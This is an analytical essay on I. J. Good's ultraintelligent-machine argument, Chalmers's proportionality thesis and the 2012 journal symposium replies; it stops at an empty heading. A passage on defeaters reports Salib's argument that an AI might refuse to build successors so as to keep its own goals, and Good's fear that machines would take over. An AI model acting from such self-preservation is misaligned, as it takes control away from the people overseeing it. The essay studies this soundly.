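# I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and David Chalmers's proportionality thesis

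## What did I. J. Good argue in 1965?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the idea its best-known form in a one-paragraph argument in a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Few academics took much notice at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument as a set of premises in *The Singularity*. Much of the debate since then has concerned whether a more intelligent designer will keep producing designers more intelligent than itself, which Good treated as obvious.

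Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. His curriculum vitae (Virginia Tech, 2004) lists him as the main statistician there under Alan Turing and two later chiefs. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) describes him as one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

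Good came to the idea of an intelligence explosion partly through neural networks. In 1958/59 he spent a few weeks consulting for IBM, where he evaluated the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. In the IBM report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it in volume 6 of the yearbook *Advances in Computers* (pp. 31–88).

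### The argument in steps

The famous paragraph comes near the start of the paper's second section. Set out in order, it runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
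4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's opening line is a definition, so it can't be disputed, but it doesn't guarantee that anything will ever meet it. The premise that designing machines takes intellect is also hard to deny. Together, these imply that an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at designing machines than any human. But the phrase "even better machines" leaves open what the new machines are better than. If Good means better than the machines that humans design, his claim follows. But an explosion requires each machine to design one better than itself, which doesn't follow from the definition.

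Chalmers fills the gap by adding a condition that Good leaves unstated, that humans designed the first machine. Let *h* be the intelligence of the most intelligent machine that humans can design. Because humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, its intelligence is at most *h*. If it is better than humans at designing intelligent machines, it can design one with intelligence above *h*, which is therefore more intelligent than the first machine.

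This works if "better at design" means that the designer's best product is more intelligent. A designer can also be better by finishing the same product sooner or more cheaply, and a machine with only those advantages might never get past *h*. Humans must also have designed the first machine on purpose. A lucky search might find a machine more intelligent than any that people could deliberately design, and a system that was better than people at deliberate design would not necessarily improve on that machine.

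Even with the condition, Good's reasoning covers only one generation. The second machine is more intelligent than the first, but for the process to continue, it must also be a better designer. Good's definition doesn't establish this, because it compares machines only with humans. The argument therefore needs a further assumption linking a machine's intelligence to its ability to design intelligent successors. Chalmers later called his version of this assumption the proportionality thesis.

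The definition also doesn't show that the steps stay large. Suppose intelligence can be measured on a scale, and the second machine scores 8 points higher than the first, the third 4 points higher than the second, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but all of them stay less than 16 points above the first. Good's paragraph would be true of this series up to the words "even better machines", but there would be no intelligence explosion.

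Good does not say how long one round of design would take. It might take an afternoon or thirty years, depending on how much building and testing it involves. Elsewhere in the paper, he expects computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, which could have supported an argument about speed. But he uses the comparison to discuss how many parts of the machine must work at once, and never applies it to the time between generations. Chalmers adds a premise about faster hardware to argue that superintelligence would come soon.

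These gaps show that "unquestionably" is too strong, though not that Good was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that many people have since questioned Good's claim.

### Survival and docility

Chalmers and Yudkowsky both quote the paragraph but stop before the proviso about docility. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that quotations nearly always omit it, along with the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." These omissions can make Good look like a detached forecaster, when he was recommending that people build the machine early while admitting that they may not know how to control it.

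The proviso that the machine be docile applies only to Good's claim about the last invention. On his reasoning, the intelligence explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile. If it were not, humans would still need at least one more invention, a way to control the machine, and would have to find it without the machine's help. Good offers no method of his own. In 1959 he had said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. By 1965 he was relying on the machine to explain how to control it, which helps only if people already have reason to trust the explanation.

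Good gives little argument for his claim about survival. He writes that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the social problems it created as well as those "created by microbes and men". He also tries to put a monetary value on the machine. C. F. Carter, writing on economic growth, had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", but adds that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He doubts that anyone would put up more than about 100 million pounds, a thousandth of Keynes's estimated value, before the machine existed.

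Good later changed his mind about survival. Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award. In it Good explained that the opening sentence dated from the Cold War, and that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Two objections that Good answers

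The first objection concerns the step in Good's argument from what a machine *could* design to what *would* happen. Good takes it from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this difficulty could be overcome, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition".

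In the reply, a single machine rebuilds itself and keeps its job throughout, whereas in the famous paragraph one machine designs another. This removes the machine's motive for refusing in the story, but a machine could still refuse for some other reason, such as a wish to stay as it is, or people could decide to forbid the work. The reply also assumes that more equipment brings more intelligence, which is one of the points that the main argument leaves unproved.

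The other objection came from B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer. He argued on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with no more than ordinary human abilities would not repay its cost, but thought it "fairly probable" that, if people could build one, they could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost".

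This is an early and bold assumption about returns. The first half of the money takes the builders from nothing to an ordinary human mind, and the second half takes them far past the cleverest person who ever lived, as the definition requires. Good does not derive the figure. If each further gain in intelligence cost ten times as much as the one before, Bowden's objection would apply again with more force, because the next machine up would be worse value for money than the human-level one.

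A remark later in the paper suggests why Good expected the last stage to cost little. In his opinion, nothing in a child's later intellectual development is as remarkable as a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds. If so, he writes, most of the struggle will lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. This remark concerns how much intelligence human builders get for their money, whereas the explosion depends on how much more intelligence a machine can produce by using its own. One of these returns could be high while the other was low.

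### The rest of the paper and the forecast

Most of the paper is about brains, memory and meaning. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and he wanted a theory of how such a network could remember and understand. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of the cell assembly, a large group of neurons that fires as a unit for about half a second while suppressing activity in the rest of the cortex. An assembly might stand for a word or a familiar phrase. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for perhaps ten seconds after the assembly breaks up and help trigger the next assembly that contains them.

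On this theory, recalling a memory resembles finding a document in a library by its index terms. Each clue adds to the case for one memory over others. When the clues are independent, Good's rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ)

Here D is the memory or document, the Ws are the clues, and I(D : W) is the amount of information that a clue provides about D. Good suggests that the brain stores these amounts physically, in the subassemblies that two assemblies share. The meaning of a statement would be the subassemblies that it leaves active. He thinks meaning reduces the number of links the brain has to store. If people can word every proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that linked wordings would need 10,000 links for each link between propositions.

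Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating together, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. The machine would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

All of this concerns the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines will design the later ones, Good writes, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is reasonable for machines beyond human understanding, but it means he gives no theory of the intelligence explosion. He has equations for recall and for the strength of the association between two thoughts, but none for how much better each generation of machines would be than the last.

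In his conclusions Good judges it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against Good's sense of how hard the first one would be to build, and perhaps against his optimism about its cost. It does not affect Good's main argument, which concerns what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed. That argument is an early reinvestment argument about intelligence. A reinvestment argument infers continuing growth from the claim that a process can use what it produces to produce more. Good made his long before Yudkowsky named the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue in the argument about intelligence.

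## How did Chalmers rebuild the argument, and what is the proportionality thesis?

Chalmers wanted to state the argument so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For simplicity, he assumed that every system has an intelligence score. He judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether a machine is conscious. He did not count extra speed as extra intelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

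1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods. A defeater is anything that stops systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. If the term covered everything that could prevent an intelligence explosion, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. Under the narrower definition, a machine that can't design a better one counts against the argument.

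Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate designers should be able to produce it faster. He supports the extension premise by arguing that people will probably reach AI by a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

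### The amplification argument

Good's reasoning covered only one generation of machines. To extend it to later generations, Chalmers labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, as AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system is "significantly more intelligent" than another if it is more intelligent by at least δ. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and is significantly more intelligent than it.

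1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever an AIₙ exists, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

The first step is true by definition. Step 2 rests on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator can create. AI₀ created AI₁, so AI₁ is one of the systems AI₀ can create. AI₁ can therefore create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. Absent defeaters, it will do so, creating AI₂. Since AI₂ is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁, the same reasoning yields AI₃, and so on by mathematical induction.

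After *n* generations, the total rise is at least *n* × δ, which exceeds any finite score if *n* is large enough. Good's wording allowed gains that halve each time and add up to very little. The fixed minimum gap δ rules these out, but it is an assumption, introduced in the supporting claim.

### Three versions of the proportionality thesis

Chalmers names this assumption the proportionality thesis and calls it the most crucial one in the argument. He gives several versions of it that are not equivalent.

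Informally, the thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in design capacity, the highest level of intelligence that a system can build into another system. This is stronger than the supporting claim, which requires a machine that is ahead of its creator by 5δ in intelligence to be ahead by only δ in design capacity. The induction needs a guaranteed minimum gain, and proportionality is one way to guarantee it.

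The formal version uses ratios. Write G(a) for the intelligence of system *a*, and G′(a) for its design capacity. G "strictly tracks" G′ if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

A system 10% more intelligent than another must then have a design capacity at least 10% higher.

In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers again uses δ to state the thesis that, among systems of a certain class, a gain of δ in intelligence yields a gain of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He describes δ there as a difference, so the natural reading is that it means points on a scale.

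Intelligence rises faster if each generation improves on the last by a fixed ratio rather than a fixed difference. Suppose humans score 1 and the first AI+ scores 1.1. With a fixed difference, the next machines score 1.2 and 1.3, and a hundredfold rise takes 990 generations. With a fixed ratio, they score 1.21 and 1.33, and the same rise takes 49 generations. Under the fixed difference, percentage gains shrink from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%, but intelligence keeps rising. Evidence that percentage gains are falling would therefore refute the ratio version but not the difference version.

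Neither version is enough without a takeoff point, a designer able to build something more intelligent than itself. Suppose every designer can build a system with 90% of its own intelligence. Design capacity is then proportional to intelligence, yet each generation is less intelligent than the last.

### The argument without general intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that one scale could cover both people and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two specific capacities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have G. His example is programming ability. The second, H, is a capacity that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. H need not be self-amplifying, but it must rise with G at least loosely, so that for every level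 of H, some level of G guarantees it.

The proof now reads G as the chosen capacity and G′ as the ability to build it into another system.

1. Humans can create a system with more G than they have. Call humans AI₀ and the new system AI₁, and let *r* be G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. By strict tracking, G′(AI₁) is at least *r* times G′(AI₀).
3. Since humans created AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁).
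4. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ whose G is at least *r* times G(AI₁).
5. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later system, so after *n* generations G is at least *r*ⁿ times the human level.
6. Because *r* is greater than 1, *r*ⁿ eventually passes any level, and H passes any level with it.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It counts generations without specifying how long each one takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at a month each, or 980 years at twenty years each, so "soon after" needs a separate premise about faster hardware. The proof also leaves out cost, because G′ measures the best system a designer can create, whatever the price.

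Using programming ability as G avoids the dispute over general intelligence, but whether G is linked to H becomes a separate question. Chalmers lists several capacities as reasons to care about an explosion, including doing science, making weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. He finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. A better programmer need not be happier, though it may be better at creating happy systems. He notes that this weaker link would be enough if designers chose to use that ability.

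### An illustration

The table below uses invented numbers to show how strongly the outcome depends on proportionality. Humans score 1 and the first machine scores 1.1 in every column. In the last column, design capacity is 1.1 times the square root of the designer's intelligence.

| Generation | Constant 10% gain | Constant gain of 0.1 | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
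| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.00 | just under 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 5.90 | just under 1.21 |

Under the square-root rule, successive gains are about 10%, 5% and 2.4%, and the score never passes 1.21. A designer at that level can only design a machine as capable as itself, because 1.1 times the square root of 1.21 is 1.21. These gains closely match Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5% continue to halve. That series also levels off about 21% above its starting point.

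More intelligent systems are always better designers under the square-root rule. A defender of the thesis therefore has to show that design capacity keeps pace with intelligence, at least for long enough to reach AI++, and not just that intelligence helps with design.

### Ways the thesis could fail

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would mean that no interesting capacity is self-amplifying. Correlation obstacles would mean that a capacity is self-amplifying, but increasing it does not increase the capacities people care about. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which leave a capacity unused.

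One structural obstacle is an upper limit on intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may set one, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence somewhat above the human level is possible, but it doesn't show that a chain of designers can reach the limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several lower ceilings, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and gaps in the available training data. An explosion could stop at any of these, well short of the limits of intelligence.

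Another objection is that humans might not be at a takeoff point. Chalmers replies that people can probably emulate a brain and then improve on it, which would produce a system beyond the human level. A related worry is that designers who improve a system by small steps may reach a local peak, where every small change makes it worse. He answers that there are an enormous number of possible paths, and that a designer can foresee a promising design quite different from the current one and build it directly. Intelligent designers can plan ahead in this way and evolution can't, so the reply is reasonable for them, provided that they can recognise a promising design before building it.

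Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a 10% gain in the relevant capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and therefore to gains well above 10% in the next generation. He adds that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. This second reply is a fallback, because it gives up the claim that intelligence would keep rising with each generation.

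In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He thinks AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. His evidence bears most directly on cost, which the formal proof leaves out. Rising costs are compatible with ever higher design capacity, but they make it less likely that anyone will use that capacity within decades.

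Greater intelligence might also not bring greater design skill. The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that being intelligent at a task differs from being able to improve one's intelligence at it, an objection Yampolskiy (2017) tries to answer in *The Singularity May Be Near*. The version with G and H meets this objection by starting from a capacity that does amplify itself, if one exists. The argument could still fail if G and H are only weakly correlated, since machines might become superb programmers while gaining little ability to solve scientific or social problems. Chalmers expects enough correlation to make any explosion interesting, but calls its extent an open question.

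### The problem of rescaling

The remaining difficulty is that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm. In Ord's chess example, programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is essentially a logarithm of those odds.

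A more drastic rescaling can cap the scores. For the machines that gain 10% each generation, replacing every score *x* with *x* / (1 + *x*) leaves the machines and their order unchanged, but keeps every score below 1 and makes the gains shrink towards zero. The truth of the proportionality thesis therefore depends partly on how people choose to assign the numbers, though whether any machine is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice should not depend on that choice.

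Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that agree with intuition well enough for the conclusion to mean what it appears to mean. This excludes contrived scales, but intuition is a poor guide to exact ratios. Most people would rank a mouse below a human but could not say what would make one machine 10% more intelligent than another. The ratio version requires comparisons of this second kind.

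*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It ranks idealised machines by the computable ordinals they know. Ordinals are numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. If a machine knows its successor's code and knows that the successor's mathematical beliefs are true, the successor must rank below it. On this measure, no lone designer is at a takeoff point, although two machines that hide parts of the code from each other might produce a more intelligent one. The result is a poor guide to practical engineering because a designer could build a capable system without knowing that everything it believes is true.

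### Does the Turing comparison support the thesis?

Chalmers's only historical evidence against diminishing returns is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He suggests that the relatively small difference in their design capacities led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that gains would remain proportionate over many generations. He also points out that the example starts with design capacity, while the thesis starts with intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It also isn't clear that the gap in design capacity was small, since the computer itself is evidence that it was large.

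Comparing Turing with an average person is a legitimate way to test strict tracking, which concerns any pair of designers. But the test requires scoring what each of them could build on the same scale as their own intelligence. An average person who builds nothing of importance scores close to zero, and dividing almost any achievement by that score gives an enormous ratio. Turing's machines were also far less intelligent than Turing and could not design successors. The comparison shows that a small advantage can decide whether someone solves a hard problem. It does not show a proportionate gain across even one generation, because it includes no example of a designer producing a better designer.

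### How much of the thesis is needed?

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one class of systems, perhaps a particular architecture, whose members can always create more intelligent members of the same class, as long as people can build an AI+ that belongs to it. The series also does not have to continue forever. If AI++ requires a hundredfold rise in intelligence and each generation gains 10%, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations.

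The argument can also still work if there are small departures from proportionality. Suppose design capacity is 1.1 times intelligence raised to the power 0.98. Returns diminish from the start, but the ceiling is about 117 times the human level, and a hundredfold rise takes 168 generations. With a power of 0.9, the ceiling is only 2.6 times the human level. A modest change in how quickly returns diminish therefore determines whether the series gets anywhere near AI++.

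These concessions make the thesis much easier to believe. They also leave its defenders with the more specific task of identifying a class of systems that would keep improving for dozens of generations. Chalmers gives general reasons to expect such a class but does not identify one. In 2012 he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences.

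### Defeaters

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that humans or machines will choose not to continue. He calls obstacles defeaters and divides them into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, such as reluctance and active prevention. He expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, but admits that it can be unclear whether a shortage blocks a capacity or means the capacity never existed. If each generation needed ten times the resources of the last, a defender of the proportionality thesis could blame a defeater, while a critic could say the thesis had failed.

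Humans might ban the work, though Chalmers doubts that a ban could last indefinitely. When he raised the question at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. The machines might also refuse to create successors, either because people designed them to refuse or because they realised that doing so was against their interests.

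The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) develops this last possibility in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he explains that an improved system might not share the original's goals and would want to keep its own. He thinks this applies whether a machine builds a successor or modifies itself. If so, the machine that feared for its job would still have a motive to refuse, even if it could improve itself instead, as Good suggested.

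A single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent systems might be enough to overcome such reluctance. Chalmers accepts this if that machine is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to stop it.

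## What did the 2012 symposium say against it?

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's article in 2010, devoted two issues in 2012 to commentaries on it. Uziel Awret was the guest editor and wrote the *Introduction* (2012). Philosophers and AI researchers wrote most of the 26 articles, and the other contributors included a physicist, an economist and a neuroscientist.

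In his reply, Chalmers counted about four articles that called an intelligence explosion likely, eleven that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that were wholly so. These total 25 because he did not classify Richard Brown's article, which is about consciousness. The count is little guide to the strength of the argument, since only three of the seven firm sceptics discussed his premises in detail. The supporters also differed in what they expected. Chalmers places the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the four enthusiasts, but in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) predicts only that a speed explosion, a runaway rise in processing speed, may come this century. He thinks intelligence need not explode with it.

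Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis or on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. According to Awret, however, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly contradicts the thesis. Chalmers answered two other points Aleksander made, but not this one.

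Three of the sceptics thought AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. Susan Greenfield, a neuroscientist, stressed understanding, Francis Heylighen stressed the body, and Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replied that his argument can use whichever of these the critic prefers. If intelligence is understanding, for example, systems with greater understanding can create systems with greater understanding still. But this only restates the proportionality thesis for understanding. Someone who understands physics or other people unusually well may be no better than anyone else at building a machine with that understanding.

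On the other side, Jürgen Schmidhuber offered the Gödel machine as a candidate for the kind of system Chalmers needs. It is a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite would be an improvement. Chalmers was cautious because practical versions lagged far behind the theory. Even a working Gödel machine would not establish the proportionality thesis, since proving that a change is an improvement doesn't guarantee that the next improvement will be as large.

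### McDermott on shrinking steps and extendible methods

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition that requires each machine in the series to be more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, the gap between the first AI+ and its creator, so the steps can't keep shrinking.

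Chalmers is right about the logic, but the definition only moves the objection to another premise. Suppose people build a machine that scores 8 points above them, so that δ is 8, and the best machine it can build scores only 4 points higher again. The second machine is an improvement, but too small an improvement to count as the next member of the series, so the series ends after one machine. The premise that each machine will create a successor is then false. Chalmers accepts that a critic could question this premise, which he derives from the proportionality thesis, but says that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so. That is fair, because McDermott shows only that gains could shrink, not that they would. But defining the steps as large doesn't give any reason to think that a machine could take them.

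McDermott also argued that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers had suggested that people might reach human-level AI by direct programming, machine learning or artificial evolution, and then extend the method to reach AI+. Awret reports that McDermott doubted all three and thought hardware breakthroughs too unpredictable to guarantee further progress.

Chalmers answered that he uses extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods as the old ones run out, much as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors. A succession of limited methods can go further than any one of them, but each generation would have to find methods good enough to stop the gains from shrinking, and the only reason to expect this is the proportionality thesis itself.

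### The argument from computational complexity

In a separate note, McDermott (2012) put the point about methods in mathematical form. The note's *Theorem (informal statement)* is that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a delivery route visits every address within a given mileage, but no known method quickly finds such a route in every case. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case the theorem rules out extendible methods as McDermott defined them.

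Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the risks of advanced AI, agreed that P probably differs from NP but rejected McDermott's definition. It required the program produced at each step to solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem of the size set for that step in one of the hardest classes in NP. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs improve themselves until they vastly outperform humans. A program that found good routes for almost every real delivery round could beat all human planners and still fail on contrived cases. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this rebuttal.

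The rebuttal doesn't resolve McDermott's informal doubt about whether any actual method is extendible enough. Muehlhauser thought Chalmers's reply dealt adequately with the rest. He also explained that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a miscommunication with the editors, and recommended the corrected version on McDermott's website.

Hard problems could also slow a chain of designers without stopping it. If a designer must try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Intelligent designers avoid much of this work by finding shortcuts, but the theorem does not show how much work shortcuts can save.

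### Hutter on upper limits

Hutter largely agreed with Chalmers but thought he had not explained what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, based on its expected performance across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but real agents might approach it. Hutter says that, taken at face value, this upper bound makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

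He illustrates the point with games. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, so no machine can play more intelligently than this strategy allows. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but this would take an impractical amount of computing. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without reaching the limit.

Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence, *I*, of 1, and the best program available at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*. As *t* approaches 1, the programs approach perfect play, and nothing explodes. If people instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), the same programs head towards infinity:

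| Original score, *I* | Rescaled score, 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

The last step is a gain of less than 1% on the original scale but a tenfold gain on the other. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, since a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only slightly better. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument depends on the choice of measure. Hutter's example also shows that a measure can turn a series of ever smaller improvements into an infinite score.

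An upper bound on intelligence weakens Chalmers's argument less if humans are far below it. AI++ is a finite level of intelligence, so a chain of designers could reach it before leveling off. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of his scale, but says he can't rule it out. He also suggests that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agent survives or gains power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. In that case, the differences that people care about would keep growing even as the scores leveled off.

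### Speed and computing resources

To support his fallback argument about speed, Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project.

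Hutter explains why even a large increase in speed need not mean more intelligence. If people sped up an entire virtual world, including its inhabitants, the inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see out. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it isn't obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. Speeding up an agent but not its surroundings gives it more time to think about each observation. However, it has to wait longer, by its own clock, for new information, which may limit what the extra thinking can achieve. The being in Chalmers's example could do a physicist's calculations in a second, but it would still have to wait for the experiments.

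Hutter admits that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not sharp, because many algorithms give better answers when they have more time. Chalmers agreed, and suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, then stipulating which count as increases in intelligence. That would clarify the terms, but it would not show whether a faster designer can design a more intelligent successor or only the same successor sooner.

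Hutter challenges the amplification argument most directly on computing resources. He judges that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" in a virtual society with a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. If the society used extra computing power only to create more inhabitants, he argues, each inhabitant's intelligence would stay bounded because each would still have limited computing power. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that larger groups make better decisions.

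Hutter gives little argument for his claim about fixed resources. A limit on what a given computer can do might still be far above what the first AI+ does with it, if that machine's algorithms are inefficient. But the formal proof leaves out the resources needed to build each generation. If Hutter is right, each generation will need more computing power as well as a better design, which will require building factories.

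### Hanson on growth without an explosion

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that machines would probably far surpass people but thought this followed from existing historical trends. In a blog post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he described his commentary as mostly a complaint that Chalmers had not added much to what people should already have known. Humanity's collective abilities have long been growing, and at an increasing rate. By Hanson's figures, the population of foragers doubled about every hundred thousand years and that of farmers about every thousand, while the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen. Another such jump would bring a doubling every few months. IQ scores in rich countries have also risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect). Hanson thought these trends were reason enough to conclude that superintelligence would probably arrive within a few centuries,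 without any special argument about machines designing machines.

Chalmers replied that these trends are too slow. At three points a decade, people would gain 90 IQ points in 300 years, which might take them to the level of AI+ but not AI++. He accepted that culture and economic growth may be more powerful, but said that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up required. Hanson did give one, by extrapolating from the earlier jumps in the growth rate, but it is thin because it rests on only two jumps.

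Chalmers and Hanson were also measuring different things. Chalmers was asking how intelligent a system would be, and Hanson how much a whole civilisation could do. An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows about a millionfold in 300 years, even if its growth rate never rises, but that doesn't make any person or machine in it a million times more intelligent. Hanson's objection does not challenge the proportionality thesis. If he is right, Chalmers's conclusion could be true even if the thesis is false, so the arrival of AI++ would not by itself show that the thesis was correct.

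### Dennett, Aleksander and Bringsjord

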